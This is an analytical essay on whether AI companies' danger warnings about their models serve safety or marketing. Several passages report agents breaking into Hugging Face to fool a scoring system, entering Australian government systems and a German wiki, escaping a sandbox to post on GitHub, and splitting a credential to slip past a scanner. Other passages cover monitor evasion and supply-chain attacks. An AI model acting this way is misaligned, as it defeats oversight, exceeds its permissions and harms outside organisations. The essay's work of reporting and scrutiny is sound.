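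By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It also had some evidence for its fears from research at Cornell University, in which 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples to imitate a real disinformation campaign, so the result shows what someone could do with the model's help rather than what the model could do alone. Later that month, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size version. When OpenAI released its full-size model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

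In a statement of principles, OpenAI now calls its fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", though one that led to its strategy of releasing models step by step and learning from how people use them. Harvey (2026), in *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI's Principles*, dates the statement to late April 2026. The same month, Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, had by then co-founded Anthropic.

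The case has become a standard reason to doubt later warnings, but it shows only that OpenAI overestimated how much harm this particular model would do. OpenAI was right that language models would make fake text cheaper to produce, and the public lost little from nine months of caution. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, worries that OpenAI will remember only that it "looked silly" and never work out why the decision was a mistake.

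### Awe and dependence

In their book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that for some people who sign statements about AI risk, the supposed danger is "a splashy way to hype their power". They accept that other signatories are sincere in the same passage, which Religion News Service quotes.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, is more concerned with how such language affects the public. If companies describe AI as almost supernaturally dangerous, people may conclude that they cannot understand it and that ordinary institutions cannot control it. A frightened public would then have no one to turn to but the companies that built the AI, and would depend on them even if it disliked them.

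A company's report can make a model seem more uncanny than it was. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 said that the model had persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by pretending to have poor eyesight. The card left out the testers' prompts and interventions, as Quanta Magazine (2026) points out, and writers repeated the story as a sign of what AI would do by itself.

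Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, calls this kind of repetition "criti-hype". In a 2021 essay, he complained that critics often accept a company's inflated claims about its technology and change the promised benefit into a threat. People with no reason to flatter the company then repeat its claims. The advocacy groups that sued five AI companies in November 2026 come close to this by building their case on the companies' own warnings. But repeating a claim is only a fault if the claim is unsupported. When a critic cites a flaw that Mythos found and a software maintainer fixed, people can check it.

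If Vallor is right, warnings should make people more willing to leave decisions about AI to the companies. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, before the main warnings, about six in ten already had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. A change in that figure since then might not be due to the warnings, because people have also heard about break-ins and layoffs. It would not settle Vallor's argument either, since people can depend on a company they distrust, as many do on their electricity supplier. A better test would be to show a warning to some people but not others, then ask both groups who should control the technology.

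Research on campaign messages offers indirect evidence. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. People could fail to act because they feel helpless or because they have stopped listening, and in either case they may not trust the companies.

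### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Bender also believes that warnings distract the public. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she describes companies as saying "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers. The Wire Science suggests that companies have a financial motive, because calling attention to a hypothetical threat costs them much less than dealing with harm they are already doing.

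OpenAI's vocabulary gives this argument some support. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles on the company's website from December 2015 to July 2025. In 2024, OpenAI used "safe" and related words 687 times and "risk" 386 times, but "ethics" and related words only seven times. Just 16 of the articles used any form of "ethics". These counts show which terms OpenAI prefers, but not which harms it was discussing, since "safety" can mean protecting children from abuse as well as preventing a catastrophe.

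The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Immediate harms remained the greater concern overall.

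This is strong evidence that fear of the future does not crowd out people's other fears. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and legislatures, where time is limited. A committee that devotes four of its ten days of AI hearings to catastrophe has six left for everything else, even if its members worry about discrimination as much as before. The participants also read only a few headlines on one occasion, whereas the public has heard such warnings for years. Hoes qualified the finding herself, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

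Extinction headlines also differ from the warnings of 2026, most of which were about hacking. By the time OpenAI warned about Astra in August, its models had already hacked a real company, so the warning might have distracted people from a present harm that OpenAI itself had caused.

### Blame for the Hugging Face break-in

Organizations can limit the damage from bad news by announcing it themselves. In a 2005 experiment on this tactic, known as "stealing thunder", Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that readers considered an organization more credible if it disclosed its own crisis before anyone else did. Readers who found the organization more credible also thought the crisis was less severe.

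OpenAI was too late to do this fully. Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026, that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On July 20, OpenAI's staff discovered that its own agents were probably responsible, and the company said so publicly the next day. That was fast, though OpenAI would have struggled to stay anonymous because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

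In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) accepted that its models had carried out the attack. It called this "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and said it expected such incidents to become more common as capable models spread. It also encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. A reader could easily have concluded that the main cause was the progress of AI. OpenAI described one of the models as an "even more capable pre-release model", then explained a week later that it had never intended to release that model.

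OpenAI's August 26 technical report described more ordinary failures. In May, agents began leaving messages for one another on a server meant for software packages. An internal team noticed this late that month, along with unauthorized internet use. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

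OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also highlights the company's finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when their normal tools failed. OpenAI was responsible for these mistakes, however capable the models were.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine only July 7 to 13, so their outside investigation did not cover the missed signals of May and June. It did correct OpenAI's July claim that its agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system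 worked so that they could fool it.

### The incidents OpenAI was slow to disclose

More incidents became public in September. Agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks. They said executives had pressured them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this does not fully address the accusation, which was about executives. OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behavior the company had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

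The Australian case is harder to defend. In June, an OpenAI model got into a Medicare statistics service without permission and retrieved internal files and credentials, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the company told the authorities only in September, through a general email address. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breaches himself and that OpenAI apologized the following week.

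An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since May. OpenAI had mentioned part of this in its August report, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* says the activity appeared to go further than the company described.

| Event | When OpenAI knew | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
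| Agents probe Hugging Face, from May 13 | Knew at least part by August 26 | OpenAI disclosed part in August; Wiedermann-Moeller found more |
| Agents take over a German wiki, spring | Weeks before the press report, according to employees | Reuters, early September |
| Models access Australian government sites, June | Mid-August | Albanese, late September |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, July | July 20 | Hugging Face reported an attack on July 16; OpenAI took responsibility on July 21 |
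| Tests suggest that Astra may be Critical | August 6 | OpenAI, August 7 |

On September 25, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents and was prioritizing them by severity, according to Boston 25 News (2026). He said in October that more disclosures were coming, none as serious as those already public. Constantin (2026) also reported him saying that affected organizations sometimes need time to fix security flaws first. That is a good reason to delay a public announcement, but not to delay telling the Australian government privately.

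OpenAI has since tried to set a clearer rule. On September 16, it published a framework for reporting unintended behavior by its models, along with six such reports. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* notes that OpenAI now intends to publish these reports even when it has not fully fixed the behavior.

### The Astra warning as reputational repair

OpenAI published its first Astra warning 17 days after admitting responsibility for the break-in and two days after describing the attack in detail at Black Hat. After the warning, reporters could instead write that OpenAI had noticed a danger early and chosen to slow down.

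OpenAI also stressed on August 7 that Astra had played no part in the break-in. On August 26, it disclosed that another unreleased model from the same family had used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's servers on July 19. OpenAI described this as a distinct model that had gone through different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behavior. The August 7 statement was therefore accurate, but it made Astra seem less connected to the summer's problems than the full record does.

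The speed of the disclosures is more suggestive. OpenAI took less than a day to announce that Astra might be dangerous, but weeks to tell Australia that a model had entered its systems. Reputation could explain the difference, since the Astra warning could make OpenAI look capable and careful, while the news from Australia could only bring it blame. Altman's explanation about severity also fits, because a model that might be able to attack critical systems is more serious than the theft of aggregate health statistics. Five cases are too few to choose between these explanations, and both may be true.

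Reputation repair also does not explain the warning's content well. A company that only wanted people to forget a hacking incident would be unlikely to announce that its next model might be better at hacking. Earlier warnings did not protect OpenAI from blame either, since California cited them when it sued over the break-in.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, ahead of a planned October release, is stronger evidence of responsible behavior. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short on staying within the limits users set and on telling them what it had done, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). This admission was much less useful as advertising than a claim about hacking, because few customers would want a model more for misleading them. But the announcement came on the same day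 as the apology to Australia and after weeks of bad press, so OpenAI also had reason to try to repair its reputation.

### Employees and recruits

AI companies also speak to their own staff and to people they hope to hire. OpenAI ended its 2019 announcement of GPT-2 by telling readers excited about language models and their policy implications that "we're hiring". The opinion essay *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop* suggests that gloomy reports and interviews may help companies compete for engineers in Silicon Valley, where many people share these fears. It argues that a company that truly believed its warnings would stop work and lobby for others to stop too, so the warnings probably serve some other purpose. The essay leaves out a belief common at these companies, that someone less careful would build the technology if they didn't. That belief may be self-serving, but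 people can hold it sincerely while continuing to build the technology.

Employees are harder to mislead than the public because some have seen the test results. If a company exaggerated a danger, or warned about one while ignoring it internally, its researchers could notice, and some might resign or talk to reporters. The staff who spoke to Reuters about the German wiki did a job that might otherwise have required an outside auditor.

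Several senior people left OpenAI around the time of its August pauses. Besides Heidecke, Axios named Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. The list does not show why they left, or whether people were leaving faster than usual. A resignation at Anthropic in September was more explicitly connected to AI risk. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and said that people in the industry had good reason to believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic is the company best known for its warnings, but they evidently had not reassured Coxon. Financial Express reported that other former AI employees then spoke about their own resignations and fears.

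Three safety researchers reportedly left OpenAI after sharing confidential information with an outside evaluator. Constantin reported that Altman declined to discuss the researchers with Politico but said that OpenAI still believed in working with outside testers and expected confidentiality. A company handling unpatched security flaws needs some confidentiality, but employees who expect to lose their jobs for saying too much are less likely to tell an evaluator when a public warning differs from what they have seen.

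## How the warnings compare with later evidence

A company's employees can compare its warning with the test results immediately, but outsiders have to wait. By late 2026, outsiders had run a laboratory trial, run the models on simulated networks and counted flaws in real software.

Later evidence bears on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a model had the ability the company described, whether other models had it too, and whether harm followed. Suppose a company truthfully warns that its model can break into banks. Withholding the model does not protect the banks if two rival models on general sale can do the same. And if no criminal happens to try, a year without break-ins does not show what the model could have done.

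### The biology warnings of 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed its stricter safeguards, and that it might relax them if the model turned out to be below the danger threshold. That threshold covers models that could "substantially increase" the ability of people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Jared Kaplan told TIME that the company did not know the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

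As a reason for concern, Kaplan cited company trials, graded by biosecurity experts, in which Opus 4 was significantly better at helping novices than Google searches and earlier models were. Confirming his warning would require showing that this advantage carried over to laboratory work.

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on June 18, 2025, OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach the High level in biology, at which a model could meaningfully help people with basic relevant training create a biological or chemical threat. The company would not wait for an attack before deciding on safeguards, and it admitted that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

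The prediction came true the following month, when OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and rated it High, as Axios noted. But OpenAI was judging its own prediction. More than a year later, it still rated Astra High in biology only as a precaution. That rating relied partly on four tests of laboratory knowledge in OpenAI's system card, each with a threshold based on human experts' scores.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
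|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, one of them only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. This scoring is cautious, since a model trained to refuse may well know the answer, but it also means that better safety training can raise a model's danger score. OpenAI suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be useful and says that laboratory studies might change the rating.

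### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) is the largest public study of this kind. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants received safety training and an introduction to AI tools, but nobody taught them anything else or told them which materials they needed.

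The tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants measured small volumes of liquid, kept human cells alive, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured RNA. The main measure was how many people completed all three of the cell, DNA and virus tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

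AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. In cell culture, 69 percent of participants with AI succeeded, against 55 percent of those without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered participants or more than doubled their chance of success.

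The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Both the group using AI and the group without it rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the group using AI became somewhat less confident in it, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

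Because so few people finished, the trial is only weak evidence against a moderate effect, though it is fairly good evidence against a dramatic one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they actually saw, they had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. If a reader initially thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely, and the test has a 5 percent false-positive rate, a non-significant result should lower the probability of a doubling from 50 percent to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95), or about 40 percent. A tripling, calculated in the same way, would fall from 50 percent to 22 percent.

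The study bears most directly on Anthropic's warning, because participants could use Claude Opus 4 with the safety classifiers switched off. About four in five of them came from science or technical fields, so they resembled the people Anthropic was worried about. Evidently, few of them became capable virologists in eight weeks with Opus 4's help. The results of Anthropic's own trials may still have been accurate for what they measured. Most earlier public studies had tested planning and finding information, and a model can improve someone's plan without improving their practical laboratory skills.

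The trial is a poorer test of OpenAI's forecast about future models. Participants had OpenAI's o3, which the company rated below High, but had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. ChatGPT Agent is not on the published list of models. The trial does not show how much AI helps trained biologists or what Astra can do. It also left out buying materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

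The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit backed by leading AI companies, helped fund the trial. Funders commented on the design but had no authority over it, and the main result did little to support the companies' warnings.

### The cyber forecast of December 2025

OpenAI's next forecast was easier to check. In December 2025, the company planned as though each new model could reach its "High" level of cybersecurity capability. It first treated a model as High two months later, again based on its own judgment.

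Outside tests support the forecast of rapid progress. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by the following February. The revision raised the implied growth over a year from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. When OpenAI issued its warning, the government's testers were underestimating the speed of progress.

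OpenAI never suggested that its models would be alone in this. It expected misuse to become possible with any leading company's model.

OpenAI's forecast had concentrated on malicious users. Within seven months, in July 2026, the company's own agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, a kind of harm the forecast had mostly overlooked. In December 2025, OpenAI's Fouad Matin had told Axios that a model making repeated attempts over a long period would be caught "pretty easily" in any defended environment. OpenAI's staff later saw several signs of their agents' activity but did not stop them in time.

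### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic claimed in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was a leap forward both in finding software flaws and in turning them into working attacks. The evidence is stronger for its ability to turn flaws into attacks.

AISI tested the model soon after the announcement. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it reported that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment.

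These networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Anthropic's larger claim, about flaws in every major operating system and browser, depends on whether those flaws are real, which the software's maintainers can check.

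Mythos Preview's lead over rival models depended partly on which version people tested. The first version and GPT-5.5 each finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces much of the public argument to this difference. Skeptics who considered Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal often cited results for the early version, while Anthropic's partners had the newer one.

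Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, Anthropic's newer Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (range 3 to 13), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (range 1 to 5). The ranges overlap, so the size of Anthropic's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain, but the gap was large on the harder, more recent benchmarks.

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organizations publicly recorded. The total was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. The count excludes a model's unchecked suggestions, but it does not show which tool found each flaw or how many users have since installed a fix. Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search with, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone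 had spent as much on running them.

The security startup AISLE reported that even some small models that anyone can download recognized several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it, though. A model that called all code dangerous would recognize every flaw but be useless to a security team, so a fair comparison also has to count false alarms. Epoch AI thinks much of Mythos Preview's advantage may be that it raises fewer of them. The model can check a suspected flaw by building an attack, which saves people from investigating harmless code.

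The lead maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was the most skeptical user. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the maintainer saw no evidence that the model was more advanced than earlier AI tools. Several of those tools had already searched the code and may have found whatever Mythos Preview would have found. There may also have been few flaws left.

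Anthropic's partners were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite human researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that AI had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but the company was describing several leading models, including OpenAI's. This supports Anthropic's warning about the technology but weakens any claim that Mythos Preview was unique.

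Any head start that defenders gained from restricting Mythos Preview was probably short. In a summary of its tests, AISI found that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap also applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could have downloaded a model equally good at hacking between August and November 2026. A few months would still have been useful to defenders with flaws to fix.

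Evidence of harm comes mainly from later models. In July, AISI found that agents running Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its hacking tests had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts, according to its technical paper, which Willison quotes. In the worst case, Mythos 5 opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of an open-source project as part of a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software other people rely on. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in other tests that month the models sometimes succeeded. As with OpenAI's December forecast, models acting without permission caused trouble that the companies had mainly expected from criminals.

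### Astra

OpenAI first said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and later said that it had. The company supported this finding with its own tests, in which Astra attacked one browser and one operating system. To confirm the finding fully, outsiders would have to see Astra break into many hardened systems without human help.

The best outside evidence is Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular gave the model 226 challenges involving current software and devices, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found a flaw in a widely used database system that would let an attacker on the same network run commands on the server. It also found a way for a phone app to change or delete text messages it only had permission to read. A third attack ran code through a browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, a layer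 of protection a real attacker would also have to defeat.

Irregular graded the challenges by expected difficulty, but the grades deserve little weight. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the easy challenges, 15 percent of the medium ones and 17 percent of the hard ones, while Astra solved 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. Astra's overall improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top grade, and Astra never succeeded against a fully hardened target.

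These results confirm that Astra was much more capable than its predecessor, but not that it was Critical. That rating still depends on OpenAI's tests and its interpretation of "many" hardened systems. The two sets of results may be compatible, since OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 subagents for more than a day. Irregular worked with OpenAI and praised its openness, but published a result that complicates OpenAI's rating.

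AISI's published findings on Astra are mostly about oversight. The institute estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve math problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to word its reasoning in a particular way, Astra complied 93 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for Sol. Both abilities could help a model evade monitors, but AISI had too little time to test whether Astra did so when working as an agent.

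On September 28, more than three weeks after the release, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it never went after the tempting targets that testers had planted. Both results can be true, but someone who relied only on OpenAI's would have underestimated the risk of supply-chain attacks.

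OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) recorded no harm from the model on the day of its release, but there had been almost no time for harm to occur.

### Why a quiet year does not refute a warning

If a company warns that a model is dangerous and then adds safeguards, a lack of successful attacks is only weak evidence that the warning was wrong, because the safeguards may have prevented them. Suppose a dangerous model would lead to ten successful attacks a year without safeguards and a harmless one to none. If safeguards stop 95 percent of attacks, the dangerous model leads to an average of half an attack a year, and about 61 percent of years will pass without one. Someone who put the chance that the model was dangerous at 50 percent should lower it to 0.61 / (0.61 + 1), or 38 percent, after a year without a successful attack. Without safeguards, such a year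 would have made it almost certain that the model was harmless.

Biological attacks are so rare that a year without one would be weak evidence against a warning, even if the model had no safeguards. If a dangerous model led to one successful attack every ten years, about 90 percent of years would still pass without an attack. One such year would lower a 50 percent estimate that the model is dangerous only to about 48 percent.

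Warnings can still be refuted. Researchers can test a model with its safeguards switched off, as Hong and colleagues did. A larger trial in which many people finished the tasks and AI made no difference would be strong evidence against a biological warning about the models it used.

Researchers can also watch what happens when an equally capable model becomes available without safeguards. OpenAI concluded that its fear about GPT-2 was misplaced after it released the full model and saw no strong evidence of misuse. If open-weight models matched Mythos Preview and successful attacks did not increase, Anthropic's warning would look overstated, unless defenders had fixed their systems in the meantime. Some skeptics already point out that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. This is weaker evidence because Mythos Preview was better at building attacks and OpenAI limited the version of GPT-5.5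 with fewer guardrails to approved users.

Safeguard failures can also provide evidence about the warnings. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against known chemical and biological weapons, and revised its past assessment for the worse. If many dangerous requests got through in those months and nobody came closer to a weapon, the model was probably less useful to attackers than Anthropic feared, but if hardly anyone tried, the gap is evidence only that attackers are rare. Companies could help settle this by publishing how many serious attempts their safeguards block.

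### When companies understated a danger

A company can also say too little. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but, it believed, not yet twice as fast. METR, which had seen the private version of the report, concluded in November that the public version understated the speedup.

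If progress had doubled in speed and AI accounted for 80 percent of the gain, as METR estimated, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, or less than double. Anthropic's report also covered only February to July, while METR continued its work until late October. Anthropic's sentence may therefore have been literally true but still led readers to expect slower progress than the private evidence suggested.

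In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR said it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. By August, Anthropic's best tests of research ability had become too easy for its models, and the company was less confident that the risk was low.

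The report disclosed alarming information, including Anthropic's own mistakes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by how much the company revealed without having to, but his praise was conditional on it not having silently left out the worst. METR's finding suggests that Anthropic had at least softened one important part.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, disclosed that an internal model had misbehaved in ways that the company's tests before internal use had not captured. The model was built to work by itself for very long periods, and in May 2026 it had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

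In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then submitted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they hit such a barrier. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. Monitors that checked single actions were inadequate because each step could look acceptable by itself.

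OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from these failures, and added a monitor that follows the model's work from start to finish. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the monitor caught much more of the bad behavior, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor. The company then restored limited access, several weeks before telling the public. Outsiders had seen the GitHub submission, and several used its method to set new records, but they could not have known that the model had escaped a sandbox to post it.

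In the post, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious evasion of safeguards since restoring access. The same day, its staff discovered that other agents had probably attacked Hugging Face during a cyber test. The statement was about a different deployment and may have been accurate, but it would have left readers too reassured about OpenAI's agents in general.

If OpenAI had announced in the spring that this model had passed all its safety tests, the announcement would have been true but misleading, because safety tests cover only the situations the testers thought of. Similarly, a company may issue no warning about a model only because it has not tested the situations that would reveal a problem.

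In November 2026, Axios reported on employees' concerns about unreleased models. Such concerns can alert officials and evaluators to a danger before a company announces it. But they are hard for outsiders to weigh without test results, and the employees who raise them may have seen only part of the evidence.

In the table, "none established" means that no one has publicly tied an attack to the model. For the reasons above, this is weak evidence that the model is safe.

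| Statement | Was the capability real? | Was it unique? | Did harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4, May 2025: cannot rule out the biological threshold | Unsettled; the 2025 trial makes a dramatic benefit to novices unlikely | Not tested separately from rival models | None established |
| OpenAI on biology, June 2025: upcoming models will reach High | Yes by OpenAI's own rating, which was still a precaution in September 2026 | OpenAI did not claim so | None established |
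| OpenAI on cybersecurity, December 2025: each new model could reach High | Yes; outside tests found even faster progress | No | Yes, but OpenAI's own agents caused it |
| Anthropic on Mythos Preview, April 2026: a leap in finding and exploiting flaws | Yes for exploiting flaws; less clear for finding them | Ahead for some months at most | Later models attacked outside systems during tests |
| OpenAI on Astra, August and September 2026: may be, then is, Critical | A large advance; the Critical rating depends on OpenAI's own tests | Irregular compared it only with GPT-5.6 Sol | None recorded on the day of release |
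| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026: research not yet twice as fast | METR judged that the report understated the acceleration | Not tested at other companies | None established |
| OpenAI's tests of its long-running model, spring 2026: no sign of the later failures | Yes; the model evaded its restrictions in internal use | Unknown | An unauthorized public post; OpenAI reported no serious damage |

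## Tests that separate the functions

A warning can be accurate and still do more for sales than for safety, so later evidence about the model can't show which function the warning served. The circumstances of the announcement reveal more. Outsiders can ask seven questions about any pre-release warning:

1. Did a prior written rule trigger it?
2. What did the company give up?
3. Could an outsider show it to be false, and by when?
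4. Whom did the company tell first?
5. Which audience can act on its details?
6. Does it make the product look worse as well as stronger?
7. Did the promised measures follow?

### What the answers can reveal

A rule that a company wrote before seeing its test results limits its freedom to choose when to announce them. If the rule calls for publication within 30 days of a finding, an announcement on day 20 needs no further explanation. Without a rule, it makes sense to check what else the company had scheduled around that time. But a rule helps only if outsiders can tell when it applies. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI, in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law, called language in its own Preparedness Framework ambiguous.

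Something a company gave up counts as a sacrifice only if the company would otherwise have kept it. A company loses the most from a delay when its model is ready to sell because, as eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* points out, AI companies compete over a matter of weeks.

Outsiders cannot check some claims. On September 2, the day before Astra's release, Altman asked Axios to "take our word for it" that OpenAI had far more capable models coming soon (Axios, 2026). Nobody outside the company could test those models, and "soon" set no deadline. A deadline matters because a refutation is too late to protect customers who have already signed contracts or legislators who have already voted.

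Companies can talk to officials privately. In July 2026, Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" to its plans during talks with the Trump administration before releasing its newest models, though he didn't describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). A company that wanted to alert only officials could have used that channel, since a public warning also reaches other audiences.

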